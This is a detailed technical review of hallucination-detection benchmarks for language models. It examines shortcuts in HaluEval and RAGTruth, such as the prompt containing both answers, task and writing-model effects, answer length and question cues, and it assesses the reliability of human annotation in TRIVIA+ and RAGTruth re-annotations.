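Planted errors may also be easier to detect because a capable model wouldn't make them by itself. SelfCheckGPT, which compares an answer with other sampled answers, isn't trained on labels, so it can't have learned the style of planted errors. Yet its AUROC is 0.906 on HaluEval and 0.586 on RAGTruth. HaluEval's contexts are short and contain the information needed, so fresh samples will mostly repeat the right answer and disagree with the planted one. A model did make each natural error by itself, so other samples may repeat it, and longer answers also vary in harmless details. Natural errors aren't always this hard for SelfCheckGPT to detect, however, since its AUROC was 0.795 on TRIVIA+.

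### When the prompt contains both answers

Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026) argue in *PARALLAX* that popular benchmarks put the right answer and the hallucinated answer into the same prompt. A detector that uses a model's activations could then score highly by picking up the label from the prompt, without detecting any sign that the model was unsure or mistaken.

They compared 22 detection methods on six datasets. Most of the methods use a model's activations, and the rest use its output probabilities or repeated samples. They tested all 22 on Llama-3.3-70B. They also tested a handful, including SAPLMA (Azaria and Mitchell's probe) and SelfCheckGPT, on eleven other open models, but with only two of the datasets. The twelve models have between 3.8 billion and 72 billion parameters.

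Hussain and Kantarcioglu call four of the datasets "teacher-forced": HaluEval, MedHallu (medical questions), TruthfulQA (questions that invite common misconceptions) and a set of questions about court cases. In these, the prompt contains both answers. In the other two, RAGTruth and HaluBench, models answered freely and their answers were labelled afterwards, according to the paper.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also introduced a probe of their own, DRIFT. It works as follows:

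1. Run the model on the prompt and the answer, and record the activations at four layers, between 60% and 85% of the way through the network.
2. Average each layer's activations over the tokens of the answer.
3. For each of the six pairs of layers, compute the difference between the two averages, along with its size and the cosine of the angle between them.
4. Train a logistic regression on all of these numbers (49,164 of them for Llama-3.3-70B) to predict whether the answer is hallucinated.

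As a control, they used a measure with no access to the model at all, which they call TxTemb. It compares the words of the two answers:

s = cos(tfidf(r_hal), tfidf(r_ref))

Here r_hal is the hallucinated answer and r_ref is the correct reference answer. TF-IDF turns a text into a list of numbers, one for each word in the vocabulary. A word's number is higher if the word occurs often in the text and lower if it is common across the collection. The cosine of two lists is 1 if they are proportional and 0 if the texts have no words in common.

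HaluEval's instruction gives "U.S. Highway 60" as a right answer and "U.S. Highway 70" as a wrong one. This example uses invented weights of 1 for "U.S." and "Highway" and 2 for the rarer "60" and "70". In the order U.S., Highway, 60, 70, the right answer becomes (1, 1, 2, 0) and the wrong one (1, 1, 0, 2). Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding the results gives 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. Each list has length √(1 + 1 + 4) = √6, so the cosine is 2 / (√6 × √6) = 0.33. For the pair "Conservative" and "Labour Party", the cosine is 0 because they share no words.

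The main results for Llama-3.3-70B, as AUROC, are these:

| Dataset | Both answers in the prompt | TxTemb | DRIFT | SAPLMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | yes | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.54 |
| MedHallu | yes | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| TruthfulQA | yes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Court cases | yes | 0.89 | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| HaluBench | no | 0.77 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

On RAGTruth, DRIFT and SAPLMA both scored slightly below chance. On HaluEval, two other methods that Hussain and Kantarcioglu developed scored a perfect 1.00. They argue that if a comparison of words scores 0.98, a similar score from a probe is no evidence that the model's activations reveal hallucination. When they reran DRIFT on HaluEval with answers the model had generated freely, its AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. They conclude that the way the benchmark was built accounts for most of the original score, and that such artefacts explain a substantial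 part of the field's reported progress.

### How much of the argument holds?

TxTemb needs the right answer, which no real detector has. Friel and Sanyal left all such measures out of their comparison for that reason. A system in use has to respond to whatever its users ask, so nobody can prepare the right answers in advance. The 25-character rule needs only the answer being checked, so it exposes a weakness that an ordinary detector could exploit, whereas a detector could exploit the weakness TxTemb exposes only if the evaluation gave it the reference answer.

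It is also unclear how the formula leads to an AUROC, which requires separate scores for clean and hallucinated answers, because the formula gives only one number per pair. The obvious way to get separate scores is to compare every answer with the reference. A clean answer, compared with itself, would score 1, and "U.S. Highway 70" would score 0.33. But then almost any dataset would give a nearly perfect AUROC, because wrong answers nearly always use different words from right ones. The control would reach 0.98 even on a dataset without any stylistic trace. The values of 0.71 on MedHallu and 0.69 on TruthfulQA are too low for this method, so Hussain and Kantarcioglu must have calculated something else, which they don't explain.

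HaluEval stores the right and wrong answers in separate fields, so whoever runs the evaluation decides whether the model sees one or both. Li and colleagues showed one answer at a time in their main test. When they added the right answer for comparison, the models did worse. Deng and colleagues withhold the planted answer from the model. Hussain and Kantarcioglu are therefore criticising a protocol, although they describe it as a property of the datasets. Their criticism applies to a published HaluEval score only if the evaluation showed the model both answers.

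The prompt Chen and colleagues published for their judge contains a single answer. If they trained Mistral-7B on the same format, as seems likely, the model's F1 of 0.996 can't come from seeing both answers. Showing one answer at a time removes the leak Hussain and Kantarcioglu describe, but not the difference in style between GPT-3.5's wrong answers and HotpotQA's right ones.

The rerun of DRIFT doesn't separate these two effects either. When Llama-3.3-70B answered freely, the prompt no longer included the reference answer, but the errors were also the model's own rather than planted. The labels must have changed too, and the paper doesn't report who or what assigned them. Any of these changes could explain the fall from 0.96 to 0.62. Keeping the planted answers and showing them one at a time would have isolated the effect of the prompt.

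Even the baseline is uncertain. DRIFT's AUROC on HaluEval is 0.96 in the main results, 0.91 in a table of statistical checks, and 0.64 in a table of transfer between datasets. If 0.64 is the right baseline, there was hardly any fall. Another method the paper proposes scores 0.54 on HaluEval in one table and 0.97 in another. The tables may describe different runs, but the paper doesn't explain the differences.

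A diagram in the paper puts TxTemb at about 0.50 on the two datasets with free answers, RAGTruth and HaluBench, and presents them as a test of genuine signals in the model. But the results table has no TxTemb score for RAGTruth, and the score for HaluBench is 0.77. That is higher than the scores for MedHallu and TruthfulQA, which the paper classes as contaminated. By the paper's own measure, then, the wording of HaluBench's answers reveals a good deal about which ones are hallucinated.

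This matters because the paper's main positive result comes from HaluBench. Averaged over the twelve models, DRIFT and SAPLMA both reach an AUROC of 0.88 there, compared with 0.56 for SelfCheckGPT. The consistency across models is impressive, but it could also arise if every model's activations encode the same feature of the text, such as its length. DRIFT beats TxTemb by 0.14 on Llama-3.3-70B, which Hussain and Kantarcioglu count as validation. However, TxTemb only measures shared words. A classifier trained on the full text of the answers might do much better, and it would be a fairer baseline for a probe that was also trained on labels.

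Their rule for spotting an artefact is also loose. They flag a result if its AUROC is within 0.05 of TxTemb's. Two detectors can have the same AUROC but be wrong about different answers, so a similar score is weak evidence that both use the same shortcut. They also don't apply the rule consistently. DRIFT's 0.96 on HaluEval is within 0.02 of TxTemb, but they leave it unflagged in the results table and list it as the best "artifact-free" score, even though they give it no weight in the text.

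The claim about the field's progress goes furthest beyond the evidence. On HaluEval, 15 of the 22 methods scored between 0.43 and 0.58, so the shortcut didn't help them. Of the seven that did better, six were Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own methods or variants of them. The seventh was HaMI (0.86), the only earlier detector to score high. They acknowledge that most of the older methods appear to have failed rather than exploited the artefact, so their experiment can't show that the artefact produced those methods' published scores. To show this, they would have had to reproduce the scores under the original protocols and then remove the reference answer from the prompt.

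If the right answer is in the prompt, a high score doesn't show whether a detector would work without it, so readers need to know the prompt format before they can trust a result on HaluEval. Hussain and Kantarcioglu are also right to compare every probe with a baseline that uses only text. The length counts and the results of Chen and colleagues support their doubts about HaluEval better than TxTemb does.

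### What planted errors are still good for

Planted errors can still be useful for training. *HalluPeer* (2026), a benchmark of hallucinations in scientific peer reviews, used Qwen3-32B to plant errors in reviews and trained detectors to find them. It then tested the detectors on errors planted by two other models. F1 changed by only 0.01 to 0.02 on average on one task, and the changes on the other two tasks were also small. The detectors had evidently not just learned patterns specific to Qwen's errors, but they may still have learned something about the planting procedure, which was the same for all three models.

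A test on real errors is more convincing. The researchers annotated 1,161 genuine reviews from NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference, and found 20 hallucinations by the reviewers. A detector trained only on planted errors caught all 20, but it also flagged 22.1% of the clean cases. If each case is one review, that is roughly 250 false alarms, and only about one flag in 14 would be correct. That might be acceptable for a first filter before a human check. The sample of 20 is also small, so a detector that catches 86% of such errors would still find them all about one time in twenty.

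Hussain and Kantarcioglu had less success with a similar idea. One of their methods trains a probe to distinguish an answer from a copy that a program has corrupted by swapping a name, changing a number, flipping a negation or overstepping a limit. The method needs no human labels, but its AUROC was only 0.68 on HaluBench and 0.57 on RAGTruth. Training on planted errors can transfer to natural ones, but measuring how well it transfers requires testing on natural errors.

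A low score on planted errors is often more informative than a high one. Suppose someone takes 500 clean answers, changes the year in each, and finds that a detector misses 300 of the changes. The detector clearly has trouble with wrong years. If it catches 490, it may have compared the years with the context, or it may have used a shortcut, such as flagging sentences that read a little oddly after the edit.

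A benchmark's builder can make a high score more informative by having the same model write both the clean and the wrong answers, under the same limits on length and format, so that the model's general style no longer reveals the label. Some trace of the instruction to be wrong may remain, and the builder can test for it with a classifier that is given only the answers. If that classifier scores near chance, a high score from a detector that is also given the context is much better evidence that the detector uses the context.

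## What shortcuts remain when the answers are natural?

Answers in a benchmark of natural errors carry no traces of an instruction to hallucinate, because the models were never given one. But hallucinations are more common in some kinds of answer than in others, so a detector can still score well by recognising the kind of answer, without checking any claims against the context.

### A rule that looks only for JSON

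In RAGTruth, the most obvious shortcut is the task, because hallucinations are far more common in the business descriptions, which the models wrote from JSON records, than in the other answers. Dubanowska and colleagues measured how much this matters in *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, using a rule that flags every business description and nothing else, without reading the answers.

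They compared the rule with the published scores of detectors that use a model's internals. These are the results for answers by Llama-2-7B:

| Detector | AUROC | Correlation with the label |
|---|---|---|
| JSON rule | 0.712 | 0.449 |
| SAPLMA | 0.704 | 0.319 |
| Semantic entropy probe | 0.714 | 0.336 |
| ReDeEP, scoring tokens | 0.733 | 0.398 |
| ReDeEP, scoring chunks of text | 0.746 | 0.420 |

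The semantic entropy probe predicts from activations how much a model's sampled answers would differ in meaning. ReDeEP's AUROC is 0.02 to 0.03 higher than the rule's, and of all five, the rule has the highest correlation with the label.

The paper doesn't print the counts behind the 0.712, but its published rates are enough to reconstruct them. Some detectors in its tables flagged every answer in a task, and the precision of such a detector is simply the share of answers that are hallucinated. Those precisions are 0.82, 0.3467 and 0.34. RAGTruth's test set has 150 prompts per task, and Llama-2-7B answered each prompt once, which gives:

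| Task | Hallucinated | Clean | Flagged by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions | 123 | 27 | all |
| Questions | 52 | 98 | none |
| News summaries | 51 | 99 | none |
| Total | 226 | 224 | 150 |

The rule catches 123 of the 226 hallucinated answers, a true-positive rate of 0.544. It also flags 27 of the 224 clean ones, a false-positive rate of 0.121. A yes-or-no rule gives many pairs of answers the same score, and AUROC counts each tie as half a success. With ties counted that way, the formula for such a rule is

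AUROC = (1 + true-positive rate − false-positive rate) / 2 = (1 + 0.544 − 0.121) / 2 = 0.712.

The same counts also reproduce the published correlation of 0.449, so the reconstruction is very likely right.

The result holds beyond Llama-2-7B. Across the seven models that Dubanowska and colleagues examined, the rule's AUROC ranges from 0.71 to 0.81. Its highest score is 0.809, on Llama-2-13B, where ReDeEP scores 0.818 or 0.824, depending on the version.

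### Why pooling the tasks raises the score

For Llama-2-7B, ReDeEP's AUROC is 0.732 on the three tasks together but much lower on each task separately: 0.395 on business descriptions, 0.636 on questions and 0.577 on news summaries. This seems odd, because one might expect the overall figure to lie between the lowest and highest task scores.

It doesn't have to, because AUROC is a share of pairs, and pooling adds new ones. Within a task, a hallucinated business description competes only with clean business descriptions. In the pooled test, it also competes with clean answers to questions and clean summaries. With the counts above, the 226 hallucinated and 224 clean answers form 50,624 pairs, which divide up as follows. (The figures for pairs from different tasks are calculated from the others.)

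| Pairs drawn from | Number of pairs | JSON rule | ReDeEP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business descriptions only | 3,321 | 0.50 | 0.395 |
| Questions only | 5,096 | 0.50 | 0.636 |
| News summaries only | 5,049 | 0.50 | 0.577 |
| Two different tasks | 37,158 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| All pairs | 50,624 | 0.712 | 0.732 |

In almost three quarters of the pairs, the two answers come from different tasks. In nearly half of all pairs, the hallucinated answer is a business description and the clean one is not, so any score that tends to be higher for business descriptions ranks most of those pairs correctly. ReDeEP does about as well as the JSON rule on the mixed-task pairs, but within tasks ReDeEP averages 0.55.

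The individual task scores are imprecise. With 27 clean business descriptions, the standard error is about 0.06, so the 0.395 could well come from a detector with no signal on that task rather than one that ranks descriptions in the wrong order. The 0.636 on questions is more than two standard errors above chance. ReDeEP's overall score is also higher than its score on any single task for the other two models in the comparison, Llama-2-13B and Llama-3-8B.

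This doesn't prove that ReDeEP works by recognising JSON. Dubanowska and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Llama-2-7B's last-layer activations to tell whether the prompt contained JSON, and it made no mistakes on the test set. The activations therefore contain that information, but ReDeEP measures attention and the contribution of certain layers, and a JSON prompt might shift those measurements incidentally. The mechanism hardly matters to someone choosing a detector. The advantage from mixed pairs disappears if their product only writes business descriptions, and if it handles several tasks, they can get most of that advantage just by treating one task's outputs as more likely to contain hallucinations.

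Niu and colleagues published their detection results separately for each task. The problem arises when later papers report one figure for the whole test set.

### The model that wrote the answer

The same reasoning applies to any feature that goes with a higher error rate. In RAGTruth, which model wrote the answer is a strong predictor of error. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 52% of its answers to questions and GPT-4 in 4%, so a detector that could only recognise each model's style could still predict the labels considerably better than chance.

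Take a rule that flags every answer to a question if an open model (one of the three Llama-2 models or Mistral) wrote it. By the published counts, those models wrote 1,607 of the 1,724 hallucinated answers and 2,349 of the 4,210 clean ones. The rule's AUROC is (1 + 0.932 − 0.558) / 2 = 0.69. A slightly better rule ranks the six models by error rate and gives every answer its author's rate as a score, which raises the AUROC to 0.73. (These figures use 42 hallucinated answers for GPT-4. One table in the RAGTruth paper has 48, but the paper's own totals fit 42, and so does the rate that Dubanowska and colleagues give.)

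Reporting scores by task doesn't remove this shortcut if each task still mixes answers from several models. The shortcut is therefore relevant to some of the best recent results. In *Grounding Probes*, Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026) trained a probe on the activations of an "observer", a model that reads the context, the question and another model's answer but writes nothing. Their method averages the observer's middle-layer activations over the answer's tokens, compresses the result to 512 numbers and applies logistic regression. They tested each of four observers on answers from all six writing models together. *SIRIN* (2026), which describes a toolkit of detectors, also reports probe results by task.

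| Task | Hallucination rate, lowest to highest model | AUROC from the writing model alone | Probes of Rathmayr and colleagues | Best probe in *SIRIN* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4% to 52% | 0.73 | 0.86–0.87 | 0.88 |
| Business descriptions | 26% to 95% | 0.85 | 0.86–0.88 | 0.85 |
| News summaries | 6% to 65% | 0.78 | 0.77–0.84 | 0.83 |

The third column is calculated from counts for the whole dataset, but Rathmayr and colleagues tested on RAGTruth's test set, where hallucinations are somewhat rarer, so differences of a few hundredths mean little. Both papers' probes score far above the rule on questions, so they must be detecting something besides the author, but they score barely above it on business descriptions.

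Combining the two shortcuts works even better. A lookup table with 18 error rates, one for each model on each task, gets an AUROC of 0.84 on RAGTruth as a whole. Rathmayr and colleagues measured 0.840 and 0.864 on the test set for the smaller and larger versions of LettuceDetect, a classifier that reads the context and was fine-tuned on RAGTruth. Their own probes score 0.879 to 0.894.

A similar AUROC doesn't mean that these detectors use the shortcut. When Rathmayr and colleagues left one model's answers out of the training data, their probe's AUROC fell by only about 0.02, so the probe evidently doesn't need to have seen a particular model's answers. But it might still respond to something that weaker models have in common, which an unfamiliar weak model would probably share.

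*Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Shen, 2026) shows how easily a detector's score can accidentally depend on which model wrote the answer. Shen's method links each sentence of an answer to the passages that resemble it, on the idea that an unlinked sentence is probably unsupported. It hardly works on RAGTruth's questions, with an AUROC of 0.524 for the three Llama-2 models, 0.509 for the GPT models and Mistral, and 0.556 overall. On average, the measure pointed in opposite directions for the two groups, so Shen reversed the sign of the scores for the GPT models and Mistral before pooling, which made the scores depend partly on the writing model. The overall AUROC rose to 0.669, and Shen concludes that pooling had hidden a real signal.

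A simpler explanation is that changing the sign separated the two groups of answers. The change can't have helped much within either group, since both were near chance to begin with, so it must have helped with pairs from different groups. If the scores were all positive, as probabilities are, the change made one group's scores all negative and put every GPT or Mistral answer on the same side of every Llama-2 answer in the ranking. A rule that flags every Llama-2 answer and no others would get an AUROC of about 0.65 on RAGTruth's questions, close to 0.669. Shen says the corrected figure is not a claim about performance, and it shouldn't count as evidence of a hidden signal either.

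### Answer length

Niu and colleagues divided the answers to each task into three groups by length and found that the average number of hallucinations generally rises with length.

However, length works as a detector on only one of the three tasks. Rathmayr and colleagues ranked the test answers by length alone and got an AUROC of 0.712 on questions, 0.515 on news summaries and 0.482 on business descriptions. Length does about as well on questions as the JSON rule did on the pooled data, but no better than chance on the other two tasks.

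The models that wrote the answers probably explain much of the difference. Niu and colleagues give the number of marked spans per hundred words for each model, which lets us roughly estimate answer length. In question answering, GPT-3.5 wrote about 75 words on average, GPT-4 about 85 and Llama-2-7B about 170. The models that hallucinated less also wrote shorter answers, so length partly indicates which model wrote an answer. In the business descriptions, GPT-3.5 made the fewest errors but wrote the most, at over 200 words, so the effects of model and length work against each other. GPT-3.5 seems to have written the longest summaries as well.

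A higher hallucination count also doesn't always change an answer's label. Most of the open models' business descriptions contain at least one hallucination, and a longer description that has three instead of two gets the same label.

Context length is a weaker clue. News summaries average 0.29 hallucinations for the shortest third of articles and 0.44 for the longest third, but in the other two tasks the average hardly changes with context length.

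People labelled the answers in RAGTruth, so its link between length and hallucination can't come from a scoring program that marks long answers down. But even a real link only gives users a reason to be more suspicious of long answers, and doesn't help them work out which of two long answers is wrong.

### The question

A detector might not need the answer if the question already reveals whether a model is likely to get it wrong. The JSON rule is a crude example, since it uses only the prompt. Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) investigated this more generally in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*.

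One study put questions from six datasets to Llama-3-8B and recorded which answers were right. The study then used Sentence-BERT, a language model with 22.7 million parameters, to turn each question into an embedding, and trained a classifier to predict from the embedding whether Llama's answer was right. The classifier had no access to Llama or its answers, and Sentence-BERT is too small to store many of the facts involved, so anything the classifier learned had to come from the question. Its AUROC was 0.83 on ParaRel, a set of simple factual questions, and between 0.67 and 0.70 on the other five datasets, which include the questions from HaluEval and HotpotQA.

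Seo and colleagues describe three ways in which a question can give the label away:

- *Subject.* If a model is good at science and bad at history, a classifier can predict failure on every history question.
- *Form.* A model that guesses on a question with two options will be right about half the time. On an open question, a guess will almost always be wrong.
- *Incomplete answer keys.* If the key lists only "physics" as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other right answers count as wrong. This happens more with some kinds of question than others.

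They then tried to remove these clues. When the ParaRel test questions came from different subjects than the training questions, the question-only AUROC fell from 0.83 to 0.58. The AUROC of a probe on Llama's activations also fell, from 0.89 to 0.70. On HotpotQA, leaving out yes-or-no and other two-option questions reduced the question-only score from about 0.7 to 0.55.

To estimate how much a probe detects about the model itself, Seo and colleagues subtract the question-only AUROC from the probe's. On the original ParaRel, that leaves only 0.06. This is a rough estimate because the two sources of information can overlap. A model's activations might show that it lacks the answer to a history question, and the question-only classifier might predict the same failure from the topic. The subtraction attributes this overlap entirely to the question. The difference does measure how much the probe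 adds for someone who already has the question-only classifier.

These results aren't direct evidence about RAG. Llama-3-8B answered the short factual questions from memory, with no context supplied, and "hallucination" meant a wrong answer rather than an unsupported one. The probes also made their predictions before Llama had written anything. A model given a context doesn't have to know the fact already, so the question's subject may matter less. The question's form and the quality of the retrieved passages could matter more, but these experiments don't show by how much. The same method would work on RAGTruth, where a classifier given the question and passages but not the answer would show how well they alone predict the label.

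### What signal is left?

The cleanest test uses one model's answers to one task, so a detector can't score well by using differences between tasks or between the models that wrote the answers. Dubanowska and colleagues ran this test with linear probes (logistic regression on a model's activations at the last token). For Llama-2-7B, the probes' AUROC was 0.69 on questions, 0.66 on business descriptions and 0.64 on news summaries. It rose to 0.80 when the tasks were pooled, and ReDeEP's score had also risen with pooling. Within single tasks, SAPLMA scored only 0.55 to 0.60.

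There seems to be some signal, but these figures are less reliable than they look. In the same paper's table of transfer between tasks, linear probes trained and tested on a single task score only 0.57, 0.56 and 0.60. The difference may be due to the training data or to the choice of layer, since that table uses the layer that worked best on the pooled data. The results for Llama-3-8B range from 0.88 on questions to exactly 0.50 on business descriptions. Some rows also appear to have been copied by mistake, since all four figures for one classifier on news summaries are identical for Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B.

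In several rows, a probe's AUROC also equals its recall to four decimal places. That would happen if the researchers calculated AUROC from yes-or-no predictions and averaged recall over the two classes. Using such predictions instead of the underlying scores usually lowers AUROC, so the probes may rank answers better than their AUROCs of 0.64 to 0.69 suggest.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu reach a much bleaker conclusion about RAGTruth, but their text and results table disagree. According to the text of *PARALLAX*, all 22 of their methods scored between 0.43 and 0.57 and none was significantly better than chance, which they call the "artifact-free detection ceiling" for RAG. The results table lists Activation Variance at 0.78 and PRISM at 0.39. The full table in the appendix has the same two values, although the row for the best score on RAGTruth gives 0.57.

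If the 0.78 is correct, the claim of a ceiling is wrong. But the score may not show that the method detects hallucinations. Activation Variance samples ten new completions from Llama-3.3-70B and measures how much their activations differ. As described, it doesn't use the answer that the annotators labelled, so it could only identify which prompts are risky. Seo and colleagues found the same kind of clue in questions.

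That doesn't explain why the other methods, including SAPLMA (0.46) and Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe, DRIFT (0.47), do so much worse than the probes in the other papers.

The activations came from Llama-3.3-70B, which didn't write the answers. Human labels exist only for answers from the six original models. This mismatch could hurt methods that measure a model's own uncertainty, such as SelfCheckGPT, because the samples come from a different model than the one that made the mistake. But it can't fully explain the probes' results, since all four of Rathmayr and colleagues' observers were also run on other models' answers and scored 0.77 to 0.88 within tasks.

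The mix of tasks may account for part of the gap. Hussain and Kantarcioglu used 500 answers, 153 of them (31%) hallucinated, and give no results by task. They describe the material as "news/QA", and their hallucination rate is closer to the rates for questions (29%) and news summaries (30%) than to the rate for RAGTruth as a whole (43%). If they left out the business descriptions, their detectors couldn't benefit from the JSON shortcut, whereas SAPLMA and ReDeEP did benefit from it when they scored 0.70 to 0.75 elsewhere. It would be fairer to compare the paper's results with scores on single tasks, which are lower but mostly still above chance.

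The small amount of training data is a more convincing reason. Hussain and Kantarcioglu trained DRIFT on 400 answers, with 49,164 inputs per answer. Rathmayr and colleagues had 15,090 answers and only 512 inputs per answer, and they report that the probe memorised its training data without a limit of this kind. But DRIFT reached 0.91 on HaluBench with just as few examples, so a small training set is a handicap only if the signal is hard to find. The test set was also small. If it was the 20% of answers that Hussain and Kantarcioglu report holding out, the standard error is about 0.06, and a detector with a true AUROC of 0.6 could easily score 0.5.

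Even so, scores this close to chance are hard to explain. If the 500 answers came from all six models, a probe could have reached 0.7 or more just by telling GPT-4's answers from Llama-2-7B's, a distinction that should be easy to learn from 400 examples. Perhaps the sample came from a single model. A more serious possibility is that the answers and labels didn't match. The paper says that "the model" responds freely in this part of the study. If Llama-3.3-70B wrote new answers and the study paired them with the labels of the old ones, nearly every detector would score around 0.5. The paper doesn't describe the procedure well enough to rule this out, so its result on RAGTruth is weak evidence that activations contain no signal.

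Detectors that read the text provide the best evidence that RAGTruth's labels can be predicted from more than shortcuts. In *SIRIN*, a judge fine-tuned from Qwen3-4B, a small open model, scores between 0.918 and 0.935 on each of the three tasks. If it knew only which model wrote each answer, it would score no higher than 0.73 to 0.85. GPT-5.4-mini scores 0.82 to 0.89 without training on RAGTruth, so it couldn't have learned any model's error rate from the dataset.

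With this dataset, it is harder to tell how much of a probe's score depends on recognizing which model wrote the answer. The test set has only 150 answers for each combination of model and task. At GPT-4's overall error rate on questions, about six of its 150 answers would contain a hallucination, and an AUROC based on so few hallucinated answers is close to meaningless.

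## How many hallucinations do human annotators miss or dispute?

Detectors are scored on RAGTruth and TRIVIA+ as if the annotators' labels were correct. Researchers who rechecked labels of this kind found mistakes in about 6% to 25% of the items, depending on the dataset. The highest figure comes from RAGTruth, where the mistakes were hallucinations that the first annotators had not marked. But a language model proposed which answers to recheck, and many of the new labels depend on how strictly one reads the context.

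### How annotators label an answer

For RAGTruth, Niu and colleagues paid annotators with degrees in English, communications or similar subjects $25 an hour. Each page of the task showed one context and all six models' answers to it, which is almost 1,200 words to read closely at average lengths. Two annotators labeled each answer, and a third review followed if they differed considerably. The two annotators agreed on 91.8% of answers but only 78.8% of spans, where both had to notice the same error and mark much the same words.

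Chen and colleagues trained 18 annotators for TRIVIA+. For the first third of the data, two annotators labelled each sentence. If they disagreed, two more voted. If fewer than three of the four votes matched, another two voted. For the rest, the researchers dropped several weak annotators and had three people label everything.

To find the weak annotators, they used the Dawid–Skene model, a statistical method from 1979 that estimates how reliable annotators are when nobody knows the right labels. It works roughly like this:

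1. Guess the right label for each item, for example by majority vote.
2. Compare each annotator's labels with these guesses, and estimate how often that person makes each kind of mistake. One annotator might often accept unsupported sentences but rarely reject supported ones.
3. Work out the labels again, giving more weight to the annotators who seem reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the results settle.

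Weighting annotators by their accuracy can overturn a majority vote. Suppose both labels are equally common, and one annotator who is right 90% of the time says "unsupported", while two who are each right 60% of the time say "supported". The odds are 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 to 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6, or 4 to 1 in favour of "unsupported".

Chen and colleagues used the model only to decide which annotators to drop, so the votes behind TRIVIA+'s labels all count equally. The model also can't recover an error that nearly everyone overlooks. It estimates reliability from agreement, so a careful annotator who often notices what the others miss will look unreliable.

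### Two annotators can agree and both be wrong

Chen and colleagues found that a single annotator was right about 77% of the time at the end of the training. When two annotators agreed, their label was right 89% of the time.

If two annotators were each right 77% of the time and made their mistakes independently on a yes-or-no question, both would be right in 59% of cases (0.77²) and both wrong in 5% (0.23²), so the labels they agreed on would be right 92% of the time. With TRIVIA+'s four labels the figure should be higher, because two mistaken annotators could choose different wrong labels. The lower figure of 89% suggests that annotators tend to make the same mistakes. The final labels may be more accurate, since TRIVIA+ added extra votes and removed weak annotators.

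Agreement between annotators is least informative about the errors they overlook, because annotators leave an answer unmarked whether they checked every claim and found nothing wrong or only skimmed it.

Suppose that 40 of 100 answers contain a hallucination. In 25 of them it is obvious, and both annotators catch it. In the other 15 it is subtle, and each annotator has a 20% chance of noticing it, independently of the other. On average, both will miss it in 15 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 9.6 answers, only one will catch it in 4.8, and both will catch it in 0.6. If neither marks any clean answer as hallucinated, they agree on about 95% of the answers, slightly more often than RAGTruth's annotators did. But both label about a quarter of the hallucinated answers as clean, and a third annotator who reviews only disagreements would not see any of those.

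*Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports a similar result in medicine. Medical professionals, students and AI researchers checked chatbot answers about cystic fibrosis and children's infectious diseases, section by section. Pairs of annotators gave the same verdict 85% of the time, almost always that the section was fine. But Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement, was only 0.15.

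GPT-5 then flagged possible errors in 389 sections that no annotator had marked. The researchers gave these to medical experts, along with 445 other suspicious sections, most of which the annotators had disagreed on. The experts found errors in about 84% of the whole set. Even if every section they cleared was among the 389, they confirmed errors in roughly 250 sections that no annotator had marked.

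The experts judged each section, then read comments describing the suspected error and could revise their judgement. Reading the comments may have made them more likely to find an error. They also judged the answers against medical knowledge instead of a supplied context, so the rates don't apply to RAG. But the study shows that annotators agreed hundreds of sections were fine when experts disagreed.

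### A second reading of RAGTruth

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, re-annotated 2,675 answers from RAGTruth's test set and called the result RAGTruth-Enhance. They found at least one hallucination in 676 answers where the original annotators had marked none. RAGTruth-Enhance has 1.68 times as many answers with hallucinations as the original annotation, and 3.1 times as many marked spans.

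If no labels changed from hallucinated to clean, these figures imply that the number of hallucinated answers rose from about 990 to 1,670, or from 37% to 62% of the total. About four in ten of the answers originally labeled clean would then contain a hallucination.

The paper sorts the 3,540 added spans into four main patterns, which cover 90% of them:

| Pattern | Added spans | Example |
|---|---|---|
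| Unsupported generalization | 1,367 (39%) | The context describes Turkey as the easiest place to enter Syria. The answer calls it a "common route" for joining a terrorist group. |
| Numerical or logical inconsistency | 900 (25%) | An illness affected 100 people. The answer says "100 passengers and 5 crew". |
| Inference stated as fact | 621 (18%) | The context says a fraternity would have to establish damages. The answer says it cannot show financial harm. |
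| Interference from prior knowledge | 286 (8%) | The context names a plaintiff "Joe Doe". The answer has "John Doe". |

In the second example, the 100 people were 95 passengers and 5 crew. Both numbers in the answer occur in the context, and the sentence sounds right. To catch the error, an annotator would have to notice that 100 was the total, or add up the answer's figures and get 105.

Yu and colleagues used an LLM, which they don't name, to select answers for human review. They ran it on every answer, and its labels differed from the original annotation on 1,546 of them (58%). Two of the authors reviewed each of these independently, then discussed their differences. They left the labels on the other 1,129 answers unchanged and checked only a random 70 of them, finding those labels more than 98% accurate. That means at most one error in the 70, but such a small sample can't rule out several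 dozen more among the answers they didn't review.

The result is less certain than the precise figures suggest. The paper gives 1,546 as both the number of answers the model flagged and the number whose annotation changed. If both are correct, the reviewers changed the annotation every time the model disagreed with the original annotators. That could happen with span labels, where there is often a detail to add, but the reviewers may also have deferred to the model. The reviewers were also testing their own detector on the new labels, and they say they will release the data only once the paper is accepted.

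The company Blue Guardrails published an earlier re-annotation, RAGTruth++, as *ragtruth-plus-plus*. According to Yu and colleagues, it covers 408 answers from the question-answering and summarization parts of the test set. Two annotators reviewed the answers independently, and the number of marked spans rose from 86 to 865. Blue Guardrails also has a commercial interest in the subject, since it makes a detector, which it compares with competitors' tools in *Hallucination Detection Comparison*.

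The number of marked spans rose tenfold in RAGTruth++ and threefold in RAGTruth-Enhance, partly because the 408 answers in RAGTruth++ had few marked spans to begin with. The RAGTruth++ annotators probably also applied a stricter standard, because both datasets now have about two spans per answer even though only RAGTruth-Enhance includes the business descriptions, where hallucinations are most common. Comparing the two datasets on the answers they share would show how far their annotations agree, but the *RT4CHART* paper doesn't do this.

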